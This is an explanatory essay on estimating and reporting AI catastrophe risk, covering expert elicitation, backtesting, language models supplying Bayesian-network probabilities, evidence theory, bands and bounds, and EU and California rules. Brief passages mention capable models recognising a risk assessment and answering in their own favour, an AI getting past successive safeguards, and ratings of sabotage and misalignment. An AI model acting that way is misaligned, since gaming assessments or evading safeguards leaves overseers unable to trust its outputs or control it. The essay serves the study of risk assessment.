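When there are no usable seed questions, modellers can fall back on a good group procedure. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") follows nearly the same steps as SaferAI's Delphi study, and the organiser averages the final answers. Ecologists have tried the protocol on questions whose answers they could look up later, and found that adding Cooke's weights sometimes improves the averages.

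The evidence for averaging is stronger. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and the discussion may spread such an error.

### Testing on the past and the near future

Backtesting means running a risk model on old data to see whether it would have predicted what happened next. Cybercrime has enough history for this, but testing against incident databases would mislead because they mostly contain attacks that succeeded. If a modeller tests predicted chances of success on 20 known break-ins, a model that always predicts 100% gets a perfect score. The London test worked because the team recorded every baby who arrived, whatever the diagnosis.

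Predicting a yearly total avoids this, but sources report different totals. Jackson and colleagues mention large differences, especially for damage, and SaferAI's team had the same problem with ransom payments. A backtest against such data can show that a model is wrong by a factor of 50, but not which of two models is more accurate when they differ by a factor of three.

Security experts also remember the major attacks of the past few years, so hindsight would help their answers. With language models, a modeller can avoid this problem by testing an older model whose training data ends before the test period, but the result then applies to that model and not to the one that supplies today's estimates.

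Forecasting the near future has no hindsight problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, to find out which kinds of forecaster do best. It adds that nobody yet knows how to extrapolate from a track record on such questions to questions with much longer horizons.

The 2022 tournament is the best test of that so far, and its result is discouraging. Its 169 participants forecast on 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those 38 and their estimates of the long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were spread across the whole range of opinion about AI, so a policymaker could not settle the argument by listening to them.

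Accuracy on short-term questions may still be a useful guide to accuracy on long-term ones, but nobody will know for decades who was right about the long-term ones. The test was also weak. Superforecasters and experts did not differ significantly in accuracy, and individuals did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. Most of the 38 questions were about slow-moving trends or rare events that didn't happen, and it is hard to be more accurate than others on such questions.

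Short-term questions are more useful when they come directly from the risk model. Predicting the result of a trial on laboratory skills, as the superforecasters did for Active Site, tests a forecaster's belief about one step in the model. If the forecaster does badly, their estimate for the same step next year deserves less trust.

### Language models that fill in the tables

Cooke's scoring is more practical for language models than for people, because language models can answer 1,546 seed questions in an afternoon. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied it to a panel of language models on a multiple-choice exam. The weighted panel got 85.85% of the answers right with five seed questions per subject and 87.42% with fifty. The gain was small, and exam questions have definite answers, unlike most inputs to a risk model.

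*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to the medical work. The researchers removed the probabilities from 80 published networks in medicine, engineering, business and other fields, asked language models to fill them in, and compared the results with the published values. Most of the models did better than a table that gave every outcome the same probability. Asking about each outcome separately usually worked better than asking for a whole row of probabilities at once. GPT-4o did best on the medical networks. Two models built for long reasoning did worse than their ordinary counterparts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

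They then treated the language model's answers as imaginary cases and added real ones, much as the London team had. Probabilities based on the language model's answers and only three real cases per network were more accurate than those based on 30 real cases alone. On CAD1, a set of heart patients' records, a network with probabilities from ten patients scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and adding the language model's estimates raised this to 0.84. With a few thousand real cases or more, the language model's estimates made less and less difference.

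These results are encouraging for subjects with a large literature. The networks are public, though, so the answers may have been in the language models' training data. The models did no better than the simple baselines on a few networks, including one that estimates the chance of dust explosions in factories. This is only one example, but rare industrial accidents resemble AI risk more than heart disease does.

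Some newer medical tests are not fully independent of the probabilities they test. *MoBayes* (2026), a system for conversations with patients, took the probabilities of findings in each disease from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. It had no real patients for testing these versions, so it generated artificial ones from probabilities that a language model had also supplied. As in the 1996 noise experiment, the test's design makes the original numbers close to right.

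*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a better standard. It compares language models' beliefs about who has diabetes or prediabetes with probabilities calculated from a large US health survey, using only combinations of characteristics that at least 100 respondents shared. Even with 100 respondents, a true rate of 15% could easily be measured as anything from 8% to 22%, so the test can't detect small errors.

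Agreement between language models is a poor substitute for such a check. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to supply starting estimates for a study of survival with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. A radiation oncologist found the estimates sensible, and using them saved weeks of work. The three models' estimates led to nearly identical results, which would be unlikely with three human experts, according to the paper. But the models probably learned from many of the same medical publications, so their estimates may be closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

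Using language models to estimate AI risk raises a further difficulty, because they are the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise such an assessment and give answers that suit them. A modeller can reduce this danger by asking people to estimate the inputs that matter most and using language models for the rest, after scoring the models on questions whose answers appeared after their training ended.

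## Should an AI risk model report a probability at all?

A modeller who uses every method that carries over from medicine may still end up with a probability that nobody can check. Some researchers think this is still the most useful thing a risk model can produce. Others think it makes guesses look like measurements, and that there are better ways to report what experts know.

How a model reports risk matters most when someone has to act on the result. Suppose a regulator refuses permission for any AI system with more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe. A real limit would be far lower, but 10% keeps the arithmetic simple. Depending on the form of the report, the regulator may be able to tell whether a system is above or below the limit, or may not be able to tell at all.

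### The case for a number

Touzet and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, argue that numbers let people compare scenarios, weigh risks against benefits, and compare AI with other industries that already estimate their risks numerically. A numerical model also shows the step where AI adds most to the risk, and people can check its parts against trials and incident records. Touzet and colleagues warn against "quantitative bias", the habit of giving a figure too much weight because it looks precise, and they don't claim that numbers are more accurate than words.

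Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley want numerical thresholds mainly for enforcement, so that people can see when an AI system is getting close to one. If the threshold is "meaningful" help to attackers, a company can reinterpret "meaningful" each time its systems improve. Many companies also compare a new system with earlier AI instead of with what people can do without AI. If each system is 20% more dangerous than the last, each increase may look too small to be meaningful, but ten of them multiply the danger by about six.

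Some companies have put numbers in their thresholds. Magic, an AI start-up, uses a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws. Meta refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. An early OpenAI framework used a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped it. These numbers measure what an AI can do, while xAI's figures of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage measure how bad an event would be. None of them is a probability, so a company could apply them all without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

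### The case against

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects that a single probability doesn't distinguish randomness from ignorance. If you have seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know that between one and four of its six faces have stars. You might put the probability of rolling a star at a third, because a third of the faces you have seen have one. You would give the same probability if you had seen all six faces and two had stars, although you would then know much more about the die.

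Lohn's alternative comes from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for something, which is 1/6 for the star. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, which is 4/6. An expert's view consists of three parts that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. To turn this into a probability, Lohn divides the first part by the sum of the first two.

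Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the worried group who worked together on forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute, and gives their estimates as 0.1% and 25%. The two groups could have had exactly the same evidence for a catastrophe:

| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

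In this version, the groups disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked them for these figures, and their stated reasons suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

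A regulator who saw only the worried group's 25% would refuse permission without knowing that the group's view was almost entirely ignorance. A defender of probabilities can reply that the regulator has to allow or refuse the system anyway, and that a probability at least makes the basis for the choice explicit.

Lohn accepts that probability often suits cyberattacks, which are common enough to count and happen in traceable steps. The objection is therefore weaker for SaferAI's baseline than for Carlsmith's chain, whose final event nobody has seen.

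### Combining two experts

Lohn works through an example with two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The result depends on what the other 85% and 80% mean.

If the rest is ignorance, the combined Belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, which is the same arithmetic as a noisy-OR with no leak. The Plausibility is 100% because neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe.

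If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their figures gives three results:

- Both point to a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 29%

Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and scales up the rest, so the Belief is 3/71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, which leaves the Belief at 3% and raises the Plausibility to 32%.

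An analyst might also trust each expert only 30% and count the other 70% as ignorance. These are the results for all the versions, with the regulator's answer:

| What the analyst assumes | Belief | Plausibility | Above 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | 32% | 100% | Yes |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% | No |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% | Cannot tell |
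| Each expert is 30% reliable, Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% | Cannot tell |
| Each expert is 30% reliable, and both judged the same evidence | 5.2% | 75% | Cannot tell |

The same two experts can produce all three answers. The last column treats Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest possible probabilities, which Lohn warns isn't always right when experts conflict. A regulator who wanted to use Belief and Plausibility would have to write the limit in the same terms.

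The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule in effect starts from even odds, so an estimate of 15% or 20% counts as evidence against a catastrophe. Even odds are a strange starting point for a rare disaster. Suppose both experts had started from 1% and each had found separate evidence that raised the probability to 15% or 20%. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the starting odds would then give a combined probability of 81%.

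Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. If ten experts are each 15% confident and treat the other 85% as ignorance, their combined Belief is 80%, even if all ten formed their views from the same articles. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, which gives the last row of the table.

Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming, and says experts may be less accurate with Belief than with probability because they have had less practice. But the brief's main recommendation doesn't depend on any of these rules. Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would show whether an expert's 15% came from evidence or mostly from a lack of it.

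### Bands and ranges

A less radical option is to report probabilities more coarsely. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted risk assessment methods from industries such as nuclear power to AI. Their method gives each risk a band and records the assumptions behind it. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop also saw a case for estimates accurate to about a factor of ten where data are poor.

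Here are the regulator's answers for four invented estimates. Each estimate goes into the band, 1–10% or 10–100%, that contains its best guess.

| Best guess (range) | Best guess alone | Band | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (2–7%) | Below | Below | Below |
| 8% (3–20%) | Below | Below | Cannot tell |
| 12% (5–30%) | Above | Above | Cannot tell |
| 40% (20–60%) | Above | Above | Above |

The bands give the same answers as the best guesses because the limit falls exactly where one band ends and the next begins. An expert who moves from 9% to 11% still changes the decision, even though a band looks more modest than a single number. If the limit were 5%, an estimate in the lower band would never show whether the risk was above it. A risk could also rise from 1.5% to 9% without leaving its band, so the report would not show the change.

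Ranges are more candid, but if the one in the first row should have been 2–15%, the regulator's confident "below" was a mistake.

Multiplying two bands gives a wider one. For example, a 0.1–1% chance of €1 billion to €10 billion in damage gives an expected loss of €1 million to €100 million.

### Bounds

A bound is the highest or lowest value the risk could have, given the modeller's assumptions. Suppose a catastrophe happens if two safeguards both fail, and experts can estimate how often each one fails but not how often they fail together.

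| Chance that each safeguard fails | Independent failures | Any connection between failures | Failures independent or tending to go together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.6%: below | 0–8%: below | 0.6–8%: below |
| 30% | 9%: below | 0–30%: cannot tell | 9–30%: cannot tell |
| 40% | 16%: above | 0–40%: cannot tell | 16–40%: above |
| 70% | 49%: above | 40–70%: above | 49–70%: above |

The two safeguards can't both fail more often than either one fails, which gives the upper bound. If each fails 70% of the time, both must fail together at least 40% of the time, because the two rates add up to 140% and the 40 points above 100% must overlap.

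Like the 12.8% estimate for losing control, the "9%, below the limit" in the second row depends on the failures being independent. The third row uses the reasonable assumption that an AI that gets past one safeguard is at least as likely as any other to get past the second. That can settle the question, because the risk then can't be lower than 16%.

Lohn mentions probability boxes, which apply the same idea to quantities such as damage. For each amount of damage, the modeller gives a lower and an upper limit for the chance of exceeding it, and does not have to choose the shape of a probability curve.

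### Directions without numbers

A qualitative network has no numbers. Each arrow has a plus sign if the cause makes the effect more likely and a minus sign if it makes it less likely. The signs multiply along a path, so a plus followed by a minus gives a minus. If two paths lead to the same outcome with the same sign, the overall effect has that sign. If the signs differ, the network doesn't determine the direction of the overall effect.

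Experts should find it easier to give signs than numbers, since even the vets who disagreed widely about probabilities mostly agreed on their order. But for phishing, the signs can't show whether better AI makes a break-in more or less likely. Better AI improves both the fraudulent messages and the filters, so one path to a break-in has a plus and the other a minus. The signs also can't rank two safeguards that both reduce the risk.

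The regulator would get an answer only if the starting risk were known. If the risk was already above 10% last year and every change since then has a plus sign, it is still above 10%, but if it started at 3%, the regulator can't tell whether it has passed 10%.

### Who has to prove what

When the answer is "cannot tell", the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If a company has to show that the risk is below the limit, the test uses the upper bound (Plausibility). Plausibility is close to 100% for any poorly understood technology, so almost nothing new would be approved. If the regulator has to show that the risk is above the limit, the test uses the lower bound (Belief), and almost nothing would be rejected. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures could push governments towards more aggressive action.

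Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may call for cautious assumptions and upper bounds. They also favour running several models with different assumptions. If all the models put the risk on the same side of the threshold, the regulator can be more confident. If they don't, the differences show which assumption to examine.

### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced AI models to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code agree to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each major risk, but they don't have to use numbers. They can give a rating such as "moderate", a table that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

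The decision to release a model rests mainly on what the model can do. Companies define risk tiers by capabilities that they must be able to measure, and they may add risk estimates. For example, a company could set a tier at solving 80% of a set of hacking tasks and report whether a model is above or below it without estimating any probability. This would show that the model could help an attacker, but not how likely the harm is. Companies must also allow a safety margin that accounts for factors such as tests that understate a model's abilities and the past accuracy of similar assessments. They also estimate when a model will reach the next tier, and may give this estimate as a range or a probability distribution.

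California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for "material". A 0.1% chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 million, and companies could reasonably disagree about whether that is material.

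*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and a description of how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Berkeley group describes the law as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards, but the text is looser. Developers must describe how they apply safeguards based on the results, but they can choose the form.

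The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This may make companies prefer words to numbers, because "0.3%" is easier to prove wrong than "low".

### What companies and forecasters publish

Anthropic, which makes Claude, rates its risks in words. In one report, it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses similar phrases for misaligned models (those with goals their makers didn't intend). It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely", and supports this with four claims, two using "unlikely" and two using "somewhat unlikely".

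Combining words raises the same problem as combining numbers. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the four claims rest on independent evidence and the starting point is even odds, the combined probability is about 2%, which most people would call very unlikely. If they all rest on the same evidence, it stays near 20%. Readers need to know how much the evidence overlaps, even when the claims are given in words instead of percentages.

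Describing risk in words also makes it hard to see how much a risk has changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". That could mean a rise from 0.1% to 1%, or from 2% to 3%.

Outsiders can still challenge a verbal rating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from AI automating research was "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the claim. In another review, METR agreed with the sabotage rating but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its reviewers would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. With a numerical estimate,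 they could have shown how much those weeks of use mattered.

Individuals are more willing to give numbers. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one researcher's personal estimate. That estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's ratings, which cover particular models, not everything AI might become. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts experts' estimates of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

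The institute has also started a public dashboard where several language models forecast catastrophic risks in near real time. Even if the forecast probabilities are wrong, a steady rise in them could be a useful warning. But replacing one of the models may make the forecast jump when the risk hasn't changed, so the institute would need to run the old and new models side by side for a while.
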